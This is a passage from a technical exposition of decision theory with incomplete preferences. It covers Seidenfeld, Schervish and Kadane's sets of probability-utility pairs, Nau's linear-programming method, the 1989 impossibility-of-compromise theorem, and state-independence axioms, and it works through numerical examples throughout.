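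The ordering preserves every original preference between acts with finitely many possible prizes. With infinitely many prizes it never reverses a preference, but it may turn one into a tie. Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with prizes r₁, r₂, … and an infinite list of utility functions, the j-th of which assigns 0.5 to prize number 2j and 0.25 to every other prize. A lottery that gives every even-numbered prize a positive chance has higher expected utility, under every function, than a matching lottery over the odd-numbered prizes. But the procedure could assign 0.25 to r₁, then to r₂, and so on through every prize, because at each stage some later function on the list assigns 0.25 to all the prizes valued so far. The two lotteries would then be tied. This cannot happen if all the agent's preferences follow from a countable list of them, because the theorist can then include the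 acts on that list among those whose values the procedure fixes.

Choosing different values along the way produces different functions V. By Theorem 5, the procedure can produce exactly the bounded utility functions over acts that agree with the original preferences on acts with finitely many prizes. The order in which it takes the acts does not change this set. Restricting the result to bounded functions loses little generality, because if lotteries can have infinitely many prizes, an unbounded function would give some lottery infinite value. Mixing that lottery equally with a worse act and, separately, with a better one would then make both mixtures infinitely good, which violates independence.

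The collection is also convex, because a weighted average of its members preserves any preference they all share. Different convex sets can generate the same strict preferences, so the representation uses the largest one. Conversely, applying the unanimity rule to any set of bounded utility functions produces preferences that satisfy all three axioms (Theorem 4), so the axioms do not exclude any agent that such a set describes.

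### The boundary of the set

Seidenfeld and colleagues raise the objection that, if the set of utility functions is convex, a separating plane would have produced it with much less work, and they give two answers.

Proofs that use separating planes need assumptions about the boundary of the set. Suppose an agent prefers a bet on some event E to every lottery that gives B with a chance of 0.6 or less, and leaves the bet unranked against every lottery with a higher chance. Its set then contains the probability functions that give E more than 0.6. If the agent also leaves the bet unranked at exactly 0.6, the set includes those that give E exactly 0.6 as well. The bet has the same upper and lower bounds in both cases, and only the strict preferences distinguish them. Girón and Ríos's 1980 theory starts from weak preference ("at least as good as"), and its continuity axiom makes the two agents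 identical. Peter Walley's 1991 theory keeps strict preference but requires it to be open, which also settles the boundary by assumption.

For the same reason, the inductive proof needs extra care when it gives an act a value at one end of its range. If 0.6 itself is excluded, declaring the bet equal to the 0.6 lottery would contradict a preference the agent already has. Sometimes the contradiction appears only in the limit, after combining many preferences. The axioms can even rule out both a preference for X over Y and indifference between them without implying a preference for Y. The proof adds these missing preferences before determining whether an endpoint is allowed.

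The other answer concerns the functions that split into one probability and one utility. With finitely many prizes, every V is a table v(s,c), and the tables form a convex set, but those that split this way generally do not. For example, when two agents differ in both beliefs and values, the only probability–utility pairs that agree with all their shared preferences are their own two. Such pairs can lie on the boundary of the set of tables, so a proof that assumes the set includes all of its boundary, or none of it, also assumes an answer to whether the set contains any pairs.

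Nau accepts a closed boundary in exchange for a much shorter proof, which seems worthwhile for most practical records. Few people could say whether they would still prefer a bet to a lottery at exactly 0.6, and moving the threshold to 0.601 would rarely change an analyst's advice. The boundary matters when the only pairs that fit a record lie on it.

### From a list of preferences to a set of pairs

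Nau assumes finitely many states and prizes, and an agent that reports weak preferences. His continuity axiom is simpler than axiom 3: if each Xₙ is at least as good as the corresponding Yₙ, then the limit of the Xₙ is at least as good as the limit of the Yₙ. Whether X is at least as good as Y then depends only on the differences between the two acts' chances of each prize in each state. If the agent favours two such lists of differences, it also favours their sum and any positive multiple of either. The favoured differences therefore form a closed convex cone, and a separating plane gives the matching closed convex set of tables. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that the axioms for incomplete preferences over horse lotteries are equivalent to a theory of which gambles an agent finds desirable.

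For a finite record, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Write down a table with unknown entries. Set v(s,W) to 0 in every state, and let the entries for B add up to 1, so that v(s,B) is the probability of s. Every other entry in a row lies between 0 and the entry for B. This assumes that W and B are the worst and best prizes in every state.
2. Turn each recorded preference into an inequality. If X(s,c) is the chance that X gives to prize c in state s, a preference for X over Y becomes Σ [X(s,c) − Y(s,c)] v(s,c) ≥ 0, with the sum running over all states and prizes. The tables that satisfy every inequality form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.
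3. Keep only the tables in the polytope that are pairs, which means that v(s,c) = p(s)u(c) throughout. If none remain, no agent whose values are the same in every state could have all the recorded preferences.

Nau finishes by adding all the weighted averages of the remaining tables. This restores convexity without changing any preference.

After the second step, linear programming can test whether the record implies a further preference for X over Y. It finds the table in the polytope that is least favourable to X, and the preference follows if X still does at least as well as Y. The third step is harder because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. When there is only one prize between W and B, a simple method is to fix its utility u, which makes the inequalities linear in the probabilities, and repeat the calculation for other values of u.

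This framework does not fully capture strict preferences, because a weak inequality means only that X is no worse than Y. An analyst who needs to represent strict preference has to add a margin. For instance, if the agent says that a prize is better than a 0.10 chance of B, the analyst can record that it is at least as good as a 0.11 chance.

### Three states and three prizes

Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with three states and three prizes (W, r and B) that is small enough to solve by hand. The agent has ranked seven acts, listed here from worst to best. In the middle column, pⱼ stands for v(j,B) and tⱼ for v(j,r), the values v assigns to B and r in state j. In the last column, v factors into a probability and a utility, so tⱼ = pⱼu, where u is the utility of r.

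| Act | Value in any table | Value for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of W or "r in state 3, otherwise W" | ½t₃ | ½p₃u |
| B in state 1, otherwise W | p₁ | p₁ |
| r in state 3, otherwise W | t₃ | p₃u |
| B in state 2, otherwise W | p₂ | p₂ |
| B in state 3, otherwise W | p₃ | p₃ |
| r in every state | t₁ + t₂ + t₃ | u |
| Even chance of B or "B in state 3, otherwise W" | ½p₃ + ½ | ½p₃ + ½ |

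(In the original, the last act mixes the bet on state 3 with r instead of B. This must be a misprint, since mixing r with something worse cannot produce something better than r.)

Each value has to exceed the one above it, so a pair fits the record exactly when

½p₃u < p₁ < p₃u < p₂ < p₃ < u < ½p₃ + ½

These inequalities imply preferences that the agent never stated. For example, r is better than a one-in-three chance of B, because the agent ranks r above a bet on each of the three states, and an equal mixture of the three bets gives a one-third chance of B whichever state is actual.

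The inequalities also imply that r is better than a 0.4 chance of B, which is much less obvious. Since p₁ is below p₃u and p₂ is below p₃, the three probabilities add up to less than p₃u + p₃ + p₃, or p₃(2 + u). They add up to 1, so p₃(2 + u) is greater than 1. Since p₃ is below u, u(2 + u) is also greater than 1, so u is above √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Similar algebra with the other inequalities shows that u is below about 0.737. Replacing the strict inequalities with weak ones, as Nau's method does, would only add the endpoints, and r would still be better than a 0.4 chance of B.

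The third step of the procedure is essential to this result. The following table satisfies all six recorded preferences, but it isn't a pair:

| | W | r | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.35 |

Here r is worth almost as much as B in state 3 and almost nothing in the other two states. Its total value is 0.365, so a 0.4 chance of B ranks above r in this table. Across the whole polytope, the value of r can be arbitrarily close to one third. The first three axioms alone therefore imply only the easy preference. An observer can attribute the stronger one to the agent only by assuming that r has the same utility in every state.

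For any fixed u, the probabilities that fit the record form a convex set. If u is 0.5, they fill a four-sided region whose corners (p₁, p₂, p₃) are roughly (0.20, 0.40, 0.40), (0.11, 0.44, 0.44), (0.125, 0.375, 0.50) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The region changes with u, and shrinks to almost a single point when u is just above 0.414.

### Learning that one state is ruled out

Suppose the agent learns that the actual state is 1 or 2. Its preferences already include a ranking for this case, namely its ranking of acts that differ only in states 1 and 2.

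If two acts yield the same prize in state 3, the preference between them does not depend on what that prize is. Let X and Y agree in state 3, and let X′ and Y′ be the same two acts with some other common prize there. An even mixture of X and Y′ is the same act as an even mixture of Y and X′. If X ≺ Y, independence implies that the mixture of X and Y′ is below the mixture of Y and Y′. The mixture of Y and X′ is therefore also below the mixture of Y and Y′, and removing Y from both sides gives X′ ≺ Y′. So for any event e there is a single set of conditional preferences, and Seidenfeld and colleagues show that it satisfies whichever of the axioms the original preferences did. The agent has these conditional preferences before it learns anything. Whether it will still act on them afterwards is a separate question about choice over time.

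For a single probability function, the rule for learning e is to drop the states outside e and divide the remaining probabilities by p(e), their total. Applied to a table, this means deleting the rows outside e and dividing the remaining entries by p(e), which leaves the utilities unchanged. Theorem 8 relates the two sets:

- If a table belongs to the set for the original preferences and gives e a positive probability, the updated table belongs to the set for the conditional preferences.
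- Every table in the set for the conditional preferences comes from updating some table in the original set, provided that e is not potentially null and that the table doesn't use an endpoint that the original preferences exclude.

An event is potentially null when the agent has no preference between any two acts that differ only in that event. This is weaker than being sure that the event won't happen. Suppose the probability of state 1 lies anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so that state 2 might have probability 0. The agent doesn't prefer a bet on state 2 to getting W for certain, because the bet might be worthless. But it isn't indifferent between them, because replacing one with the other in a mixture can change its preferences. An equal mixture of the bets on states 1 and 2 gives an even chance of B in both states, which the agent prefers to a 0.3 chance of B. If W replaces the bet on state 2,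 the mixture is worth between 0.25 and 0.5, and the agent cannot rank it against a 0.3 chance of B. Conditional on state 2, however, the agent has no preferences at all, even between W and B. The theorem excludes potentially null events because these conditional preferences are too uninformative to recover the utilities in the original set.

The proviso about endpoints also concerns the boundary. When we look only at acts that differ inside e, a value at the end of an act's range may seem acceptable even when preferences involving other states rule it out. In that case the conditional set contains a table on its boundary that no table in the original set produces.

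Neither problem prevents updating in the three-state example. Learning that state 3 is ruled out gives a set of pairs (u, q₁), where q₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) is the new probability of state 1. At u = 0.5, q₁ can be anything between 0.2 and 0.5, but at u = 0.415 it must lie between about 0.291 and 0.294. The range of q₁ therefore depends heavily on how much the agent values r.

Seidenfeld and colleagues show that this set isn't convex by giving two members whose midpoint lies outside it. The first has u = 0.415 and q₁ = 0.293, from probabilities of about 0.1716, 0.4139 and 0.4145 for the three states. The second has u = 0.455 and q₁ = 0.379, from probabilities of about 0.2066, 0.3386 and 0.4548. Their midpoint has u = 0.435 and q₁ = 0.336. To belong to the set, it would need p₁ = 0.336(1 − p₃) and p₁ < 0.435p₃, which together require p₃ > 0.4357. But p₃ must also be less than u, which is 0.435.

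The margin is small, but the failure is not due to rounding. For any u, the inequalities p₁ < p₃u and p₃ < u keep q₁ below u²/(1 − u). This limit rises at an increasing rate as u increases, so a straight line between two points just under the curve can pass above it. At u = 0.435, the limit is about 0.335. An adviser who averaged the two views would attribute to the agent a view that contradicts the agent's recorded preferences. At that midpoint, the agent would have to prefer a bet on state 3 to a sure r, or a bet on state 1 to receiving r in state 3.

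## Checking whether the set factors into beliefs and values

A set of probability–utility pairs factors when it is a product set, meaning that it consists of every combination of some set of probabilities with some set of utilities. An analyst can then report the agent's beliefs and values separately, as in the standard theory with its single probability and single utility. Sets derived from preferences often fail to factor because some combinations contradict one of the agent's preferences. The average of two pairs that fit the agent's preferences may also fall outside the set, either because it is a table that does not correspond to any probability–utility pair or because it is a pair that does not fit those preferences.

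### One preference can link belief to value

Suppose an agent prefers a sure prize r to a bet that pays B if an event E happens and W otherwise. The bet's expected utility is p(E) and the prize's is u(r), so a pair fits this preference exactly when

p(E) < u(r)

A pair with p(E) = 0.1 and u(r) = 0.2 fits, and so does a pair with p(E) = 0.5 and u(r) = 0.6. If we combine the probability from the second pair with the utility from the first, we get p(E) = 0.5 and u(r) = 0.2, which does not fit, even though each number belongs to a pair that does.

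An agent could easily end up with such a link. Suppose it has two advisers, each with their own beliefs and values, and prefers one act to another only when both advisers do. Its set then contains each adviser's pair of beliefs and values, but it need not contain one adviser's beliefs paired with the other's values. Karni and Vierø remark that when an agent's beliefs and tastes are both incomplete, the two generally interact.

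A set factors exactly when, for any two of its pairs, exchanging their utilities gives two pairs that also fit the preferences. If there is only one prize between W and B, this means that the same probabilities are allowed at every allowed utility. In the example with three states, the agent ranked r above a bet on state 3, so p₃ had to be below u. That set does not factor, because p₃ can be 0.45 when u is 0.5 but not when u is 0.42.

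Comparing a prize with a bet does not always create a link between probability and utility. If the agent's other answers already put p(E) at 0.3 or below and u(r) at 0.4 or above, its preference for r over the bet follows from them and rules out no further combinations of the two.

An observer can also find a link without calculating the whole set. In a product set, some pair combines the highest p(E) with the lowest u(r), so the agent can prefer r to the bet only if the lowest u(r) is at least as high as the highest p(E). Apart from borderline cases, the agent must then rank some roulette lottery over W and B below r and above the bet. If the agent prefers r to the bet and no such lottery exists, its set does not factor. For example, an agent whose only pairs of p(E) and u(r) are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6) prefers r to the bet, but it cannot rank either of them against a 0.3 chance of B,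 and no other chance of B ranks between them.

This test works only because the value of r depends only on the utility function and the value of the bet only on the probability function. When the values of both acts depend on both functions, their ranges can overlap even though the agent ranks the acts and its set does factor.

Questions about beliefs alone cannot reveal a link between beliefs and values. When a bet on an event E and a lottery have the same two prizes, only p(E) matters to the comparison. So for every set of pairs, the stakes do not affect the width of the agent's belief gap for E. Karni and Vierø prove this for preferences with the product form, but because it also holds without the product form, an experimenter cannot test for that form by varying the stakes.

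### Two ways to average two pairs

Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example, which Nau also uses, with two states, three prizes (W, r and B) and two pairs of a probability and a utility. In the first pair, the "low view", state 1 has probability 0.1 and r has utility 0.1. In the second, the "high view", state 1 has probability 0.3 and r has utility 0.4. The agent strictly prefers one act to another exactly when that act has higher expected utility on both views.

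An analyst looking for a compromise could average the two tables entry by entry:

| | Low view | High view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in state 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
| B in state 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| r in state 2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.185 |
| B in state 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Utility of r in state 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.325 |
| Utility of r in state 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.231 |

The last two rows show the entry for r divided by the entry for B in the same state. The averaged table agrees with every preference that the two views share, but it is not a pair, since the value of r is 0.325 in state 1 and 0.231 in state 2. Each view on its own gives r the same value in both states. The averaged values differ because the high view gives state 1 three times the probability that the low view does, so it has three times the weight there: ¼ × 0.1 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.325. In state 2 the low view has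 more weight, 0.9 compared with 0.7 for the high view.

The analyst could instead average the probabilities and the utilities separately. This gives the pair p = 0.2 and u = 0.25, which contradicts a preference that both views share. Let X give r in state 1 and a 0.05 chance of B in state 2, and let Y give an even chance of B in state 1, and W in state 2.

- Low view: X is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055, and Y is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
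- High view: X is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155, and Y is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- Separate averages: X is worth 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09, and Y is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The agent prefers X, but an analyst using the separate averages would recommend Y. (The conditional set in the three-state example was not convex in this sense.) Averaging the tables preserves the shared preferences, but r no longer has a constant value. Averaging the components keeps that value constant but loses one of the shared preferences.

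### The 1989 theorem

No other kind of averaging solves this problem. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that if two agents differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but rank some two prizes in the same order, the only probability-utility pairs that respect all of their shared strict preferences are the agents' own. They restated this result as the first theorem of their 1995 paper. It applies equally to a single agent who is undecided between two such pairs.

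When there are finitely many states and prizes, the proof takes two steps. Let W be the worse and B the better of the two prizes that both views rank in the same order. They need not be the worst and best prizes overall. In both views' tables and in any table proposed as a compromise, let v(s,W) be 0 in every state s and let the entries for B add up to 1 across states.

The first step is to show that any compromise table v must be a weighted average of the tables v₁ and v₂ of the two views. Suppose it were not. By a standard fact of linear algebra, there would then be two acts X and Y that tie under v₁ and under v₂ but not under v. Suppose v ranks X below Y. Now compare "X with chance 1 − ε, otherwise B" with "Y with chance 1 − ε, otherwise W". Both views prefer the mixture with X, because X and Y tie and B is better than W. But if ε is small enough, v still ranks the mixture with X lower,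 so v does not respect a shared preference. Therefore

v(s,c) = a v₁(s,c) + b v₂(s,c)

Because of how we scaled the tables, a and b add up to 1. Neither can be negative. If b were negative, we could choose acts X and Y such that X is only slightly better than Y under v₁ but much better under v₂, and v would then rank X below Y.

The second step is to determine when such an average can itself be written as one probability and one utility. In a table of the form p(s)u(c), every row is a multiple of the same list of utilities, so the table has rank one. A weighted average of two such tables generally has rank two, because its rows mix two different lists in different proportions. It has rank one only if the two lists are the same (the views share u), the proportions are the same in every row (the views share p), or one of the weights is 0.

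We can also see this by direct calculation. If v is a pair, its probabilities must be the entries for B, so p(s) = a p₁(s) + b p₂(s). Its utilities must be the column totals, so u(c) = a u₁(c) + b u₂(c). Multiplying these and subtracting the result from the actual entry gives

v(s,c) − p(s)u(c) = ab × [p₁(s) − p₂(s)] × [u₁(c) − u₂(c)]

For v to be a pair, the right-hand side must be 0 for every state and prize. If the two views differ in both probabilities and utilities, a or b must be 0, which leaves only the original two pairs. In the numerical example with equal weights, the right-hand side for r in state 1 is ¼ × (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.015. This matches the table, where the entry of 0.065 is 0.015 more than the product 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

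The set of pairs therefore consists of two isolated points, so the agent could not move from the low view to the high view by a series of small revisions while keeping all the preferences that the two views share. The result also limits how far two people can compromise. Isaac Levi responds by restricting the unanimity condition, which Seidenfeld and colleagues refuse to do.

They add that a slightly stronger requirement leaves no pairs. Suppose a compromise must also prefer one act to another whenever one view does and the other is indifferent. The low view is indifferent between r and a bet on state 1, since both are worth 0.1, while the high view prefers r by 0.4 to 0.3. The compromise must therefore prefer r, which rules out the low view. The high view is indifferent between the same bet and a 0.75 chance of r, since both are worth 0.3, but the low view prefers the bet by 0.1 to 0.075.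 The compromise must therefore prefer the bet, which rules out the high view too.

The theorem's proof relies on the form p(s)u(c), in which the value of a prize does not depend on the state. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) shows that even if utilities can vary with the state, a compromise between two agents exists only under very restrictive conditions, provided that the agents' utilities are identifiable. The averaged table still ranks acts, but it does not separate beliefs from values.

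### From two points to a rectangle

An agent torn between more than two views may have a set with a less extreme shape. Suppose the agent with the low and high views also takes seriously a third view, with p = 0.1 and u = 0.4. The third view has the same probability as the low view, so by the formula any average of their two tables is a pair. It has the same utility as the high view, so any average of those two tables is also a pair. In a graph with p on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical axis, the set now runs from (0.1, 0.1) up to (0.1, 0.4) and then across to (0.3, 0.4).

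No other average of the three tables is a pair. If the low view has weight a and the high view has weight c, the entry for r in state 1 differs from the product of the averaged probability and utility by 0.06ac, whatever the weight of the third view. The set is connected but does not factor, and (0.2, 0.25) is still missing from it.

Adding the last combination, p = 0.3 and u = 0.1, completes the set, so that each probability is paired with each utility. The four entries for r in state 1 are 0.01, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03, and their average is 0.05, which equals 0.2 × 0.25. The entries in state 2 average 0.20, which equals 0.8 × 0.25. Averaging the probabilities and utilities separately therefore contradicts no shared preference. Averaging only the low and high tables still doesn't give a table that matches one probability and one utility, but this is harmless because the agent no longer has to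 use that average to represent a middle view.

If we treat a and b as the chances that each view is correct, the formula's right-hand side is the covariance between the probability of state s and the utility of prize c. For any number of views, a weighted average of their tables is a pair exactly when every such covariance is 0. If higher probabilities of state 1 always come with higher utilities of r, as they do in the low and high views, the covariance is positive unless a single view has all the weight.

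Zaffalon and Miranda make a closely related connection by treating each table as a joint function of states and prizes. If we leave out the column for W, which contains only zeros, and rescale the other entries to add up to 1, a table has the same form as a joint probability distribution. It then splits into a probability and a utility exactly when states and prizes are statistically independent. Pooling does not generally preserve independence. If height and income are unrelated in each of two towns, but people in one town are both taller and richer, the two will be related in the combined population. Likewise, averaging the low and high views gives a table in which states and prizes are dependent, so it cannot be split into a probability and a utility.

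Learning the state can remove the link. Once the agent knows that state 1 is the actual state, the low and high views both give it probability 1 and differ only about r. Any utility of r from 0.1 to 0.4 then fits the agent's conditional preferences, including the 0.325 from the averaged table. Before the agent learned the state, no pair with that utility fitted its preferences. The rule for updating a set of tables still holds, because the new pair comes from the averaged table. But an analyst who had kept only the original two pairs and updated each one would get only the utilities 0.1 and 0.4 for r, and would have to add the averages again to recover the full set.

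### What factoring wrongly costs

If an analyst asked this agent about its beliefs and values separately, the agent would report that the probability of state 1 is between 0.1 and 0.3 and that the utility of r is between 0.1 and 0.4. Both ranges are accurate. But if the analyst then allows every combination of a probability and a utility from these ranges, the set grows from two points to the full rectangle.

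The agent now faces two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first gives r on heads and a 0.05 chance of B on tails, so it is worth ½u + 0.025. The second gives a bet on state 1 on heads and W on tails, so it is worth ½p.

| Combination | r or a 0.05 chance of B | Bet on state 1 or W |
|---|---|---|
| Low view: p = 0.1, u = 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| High view: p = 0.3, u = 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
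| Mixed: p = 0.3, u = 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Mixed: p = 0.1, u = 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.050 |

The agent prefers the gamble with r, because it ranks higher on both of the agent's views. The analyst finds that the combination of p = 0.3 and u = 0.1 reverses this ranking, and concludes that the agent has a gap. If the agent follows the analyst's advice, it may take the bet on state 1, which its own preferences reject. The loss is 0.025 on the low view and 0.075 on the high view, equivalent to giving up a 2.5 or 7.5 percent chance of the best prize.

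Including the other mixed combination, p = 0.1 and u = 0.4, also removes a preference. Both original views rank a bet on state 1 above a two-in-three chance of r. The first values the bet at 0.1 and the chance of r at 0.067, and the second values them at 0.3 and 0.267. Under the mixed combination, the bet is worth 0.1 and the chance of r is worth 0.267, so the ranking reverses.

Factoring can even delete a preference that the agent has stated. In the three-state example, the pairs that fit the record give state 3 a probability between about 0.372 and 0.549, and r a utility between about 0.414 and 0.737. If an analyst reports only these two ranges, a reader could combine a probability of 0.5 with a utility of 0.45, which makes the bet on state 3 better than r. But the record includes the agent's preference for r over that bet, and the analyst used that record to calculate the ranges.

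These errors are all missed preferences. The product set contains every pair in the original set, so an act that is better under every combination is also better under every original pair. An analyst who allows all the combinations therefore never attributes to the agent a preference it lacks, but will sometimes miss one it has. This makes the advice too permissive, which may be acceptable when few of the agent's preferences depend on the link between beliefs and values, or when collecting more answers would be expensive.

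Choosing a single combination to represent the set is worse, because it can reverse the agent's preferences. If one team reports a best estimate of the probability and another reports a best estimate of the utility, an analyst who multiplies the two may be using a pair that isn't part of any of the agent's coherent views. In the example above, using the midpoints 0.2 and 0.25 ranked X and Y wrongly. Checking how the recommendation changes across both ranges would show that it was fragile, but not that the agent's own preferences already rank X and Y.

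### When factoring is safe

A set of probability-utility pairs always factors if it contains only one probability or only one utility, because every function on the other side can then be paired only with that one. Seidenfeld and colleagues also accept convex sets in this case.

An observer can check for this by asking whether the agent can rank all lotteries with known chances, or whether it has a single switching point for every bet between B and W. The observer can ask only a limited number of such questions, and so may mistake a narrow range for a single value. The resulting error is usually small, because each term in the formula multiplies the difference in probability by the difference in utility. If the agent's probabilities differ by no more than 0.01 and its utilities by no more than 0.4, each entry in the equal average of two of its tables is within 0.001 of the average probability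 times the average utility.

Factoring is also reasonable when the beliefs and values are assessed independently. Nau observes that the product form then arises naturally, and that analysts often assess the two separately. Questions about bets between B and W restrict only p, and questions about lotteries with known chances restrict only u. If the record contains only answers to these two kinds of questions, every allowed probability is compatible with every allowed utility, so the set that fits the record is a product set. For example, a homeowner deciding whether to buy flood insurance may take a range of flood probabilities from a weather service and form a range of utilities on their own. The homeowner then has no reason to exclude any combination of the two.

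But asking about beliefs and values separately does not make the agent's doubts about them independent. The agent torn between the low and high views would answer every separate question in a way that fits the rectangle, so the product set would summarize its answers accurately but misdescribe the agent. To check whether the distinction matters, an analyst can look for two acts that the product set leaves unranked only because of a mixed combination, and ask the agent to compare them. If the agent prefers one, the set needs to be smaller. If it can't rank them, the mixed combination may well belong in the set.

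Whether a rational agent's set ought to factor is a different question. Nau writes that the product form "lacks a compelling axiomatic basis", although it preserves the traditional separation of beliefs from values. In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) later gave two axiomatisations of models with many probabilities and many utilities, and new ones for the models in which either the probability or the utility is precise. Karni and Vierø rely on their work for the product form.

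Zaffalon and Miranda examine two axioms that theorists have used to derive models of this kind. They find that imposing these axioms is equivalent to using what statisticians call the strong product, which includes every combination of the two sets and all weighted averages of the resulting tables. They also point out that sets of probabilities can model independence in much weaker ways, which they use to propose weaker versions of state-independence. So the product form now has axioms, but they are stronger than needed to say that an agent's values do not depend on the state.

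These axioms do not fully answer Nau's objection, because an axiom can describe a class of agents without being a requirement of rationality. The product form implies that whenever an agent prefers a prize to a bet, some roulette lottery separates the two, apart from borderline cases. An agent that follows two advisers where they agree can violate this condition even though each adviser satisfies all of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. It is hard to see what mistake the agent makes by preferring the gamble with r when both advisers recommend it. A theorist who insists on the product form has to explain why the agent should give up that preference, and the convenience of reporting beliefs and values separately is not enough reason.

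## Choosing axioms that keep values the same in every state

A theorist who gives up the product form may still want every member of an agent's set to pair one probability with one utility, so that each member gives a prize the same value in every state. Anscombe and Aumann's state-independence axiom guarantees this when preferences are complete. The axiom is much weaker when preferences can be incomplete, and theorists disagree about what should replace it.

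### What the usual axiom loses

If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between getting r for sure and a 0.25 chance of B, state-independence implies that it is also indifferent between them within each state. So r is worth exactly a quarter as much as B in every state.

Suppose the agent knows only that r is better than any chance of B below 0.1 and worse than any chance above 0.4. State-independence applies these limits in each state, but it does not require r to have the same value in every state. For example, under the average of the low and high views, r is worth 0.325 in state 1 and 0.231 in state 2. This average respects both limits but is not a probability-utility pair.

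The axiom still has some effect. Nau proves that if an agent's weak preferences satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness, at least one pair agrees with all those preferences. Some agreeing pair gives r its lowest possible value, and another gives r its highest. This is easiest to see when r is the only prize between W and B. The overall value of r is a weighted average of its values in the different states, so if none of those values is below 0.1 and their average is exactly 0.1, r must be worth 0.1 in every state with positive probability. The axiom therefore guarantees a pair at each end of the range, but the tables in between can vary from state to state.

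### Two preferences that remove every pair

Seidenfeld and colleagues show that an agent can satisfy all the axioms even though no probability-utility pair agrees with its preferences. Their Example 4.1 starts with an agent that has two views, a low one (state 1 has probability 0.1 and r has utility 0.1) and a high one (0.3 and 0.4). The agent prefers one act to another only when the first has higher expected utility under both views, so by the 1989 theorem these two views are the only pairs that fit. It has no preference between r and a 0.1 chance of B, because their expected utilities are equal under the low view. The same is true of r and a 0.4 chance of B under the high view.

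The example then adds two strict preferences. The agent prefers r to a 0.1 chance of B, which rules out the low view, and prefers a 0.4 chance of B to r, which rules out the high view. No pair is left. The only remaining candidates are the averages of the two tables that give some weight to each view, and all of them agree with both the old and new preferences.

The enlarged set of preferences satisfies state-independence. As the weights vary, the value of r relative to B ranges over every number strictly between 0.1 and 0.4, whether it is measured overall, within state 1 or within state 2. The agent therefore ranks any two lotteries the same way whether it receives them in every state or in only one. The first three axioms also hold, because they hold for any agent that applies the unanimity rule to a set of bounded utility functions.

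Nor are the two added preferences strange, since an agent would have both if it let each view break the other's ties.

### Almost state-independent utilities

Axiom 4 of the 1995 paper, the state-independence axiom, applies only to states that are not potentially null. An agent has no preferences about what it receives in a potentially null state alone, so the axiom would have no preferences to constrain there. But this limit leaves the values of prizes in such a state almost unrestricted, even in tables that give the state a positive probability.

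Axiom 5 deals with this through a sequence of comparisons. Given two lotteries L and M and a chosen state, one act yields L in that state and, in every other state, yields L with chance ½ and W otherwise. A second act is the same with M in place of L. Later pairs of acts lower the chance in the other states to ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the comparison depends more and more on the chosen state. The agent must prefer M's act to L's in every pair exactly when it prefers M to L outright. The axiom also fixes the values of W and B at 0 and 1 in every state, which an observer needs to infer probabilities from the agent's bets.

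Neither state in Example 4.1 is potentially null, so axiom 5 holds there too and does not bring back a pair. What Seidenfeld and colleagues can prove from all five axioms is that the agent has almost state-independent utilities (Theorem 6). Write u(s,c) for v(s,c)/p(s), the utility of prize c in state s. For any finite list of prizes and any ε above 0, there is a table that agrees with the agent's preferences between acts with finitely many possible prizes, and a set of states with total probability of at least 1 − ε, such that

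|u(s,c) − u(s′,c)| ≤ ε for every prize c on the list and any two states s and s′ in the set

"Almost" allows small differences between most states, and differences of any size in states that are very unlikely as a group. The table can also be different for each ε. In Example 4.1, if an average puts 1 percent of its weight on the high view, r has a value of 0.109 in state 1 and 0.102 in state 2. With 0.1 percent, the values are 0.1009 and 0.1002. The difference would reach 0 only if all the weight were on the low view, but the agent's preferences exclude that view.

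A true pair exists if, at each new prize in the inductive procedure, the range of values still possible for that prize includes at least one of its endpoints (Lemma 4.3). Example 4.1 does not meet this condition because the range for r excludes both endpoints, 0.1 and 0.4.

Such a case cannot arise in Nau's framework, because an analyst must record each strict preference with a margin. Recording that r is at least as good as a 0.11 chance of B eliminates every average that puts less than 3.3 percent of its weight on the high view. By state-independence, r must then be worth at least 0.11 in state 2, which raises the minimum weight to 4.2 percent and the lowest overall value of r to about 0.113. Applying the axiom repeatedly raises both figures until only the high view is left. If the analyst adds a margin to both strict preferences, no table remains. The example therefore depends on preferences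 that hold by no margin, so the difference between "almost" and "exactly" state-independent matters little to an applied analyst.

### A bound that the usual axiom misses

A second weakness of the usual axiom has nothing to do with margins. Nau gives an example with three states and the prizes W, r and B. Let X be the act that yields W in state 1, r in state 2 and B in state 3. The agent judges that each state has a probability of at least 0.1 and that X is at least as good as a 0.5 chance of B. It also reports two more complicated preferences:

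- A coin flip between X and "r in state 1, otherwise W" is at least as good as a coin flip between a 0.5 chance of B and "a 0.9 chance of B in state 1, otherwise W".
- A coin flip between X and "a 0.1 chance of B in state 2, otherwise W" is at least as good as a coin flip between a 0.5 chance of B and "r in state 2, otherwise W".

Let e be the amount by which the value of X exceeds 0.5. A pair agrees with these two preferences when

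e ≥ p₁(0.9 − u) and e ≥ p₂(u − 0.1)

The utility u of r cannot be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, so at least one right-hand side is positive. Every agreeing pair therefore values X at more than 0.5. Nau calculates that the lowest value is about 0.564, reached when the probabilities are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49 and r has utility 0.743. Both right-hand sides then equal 0.064.

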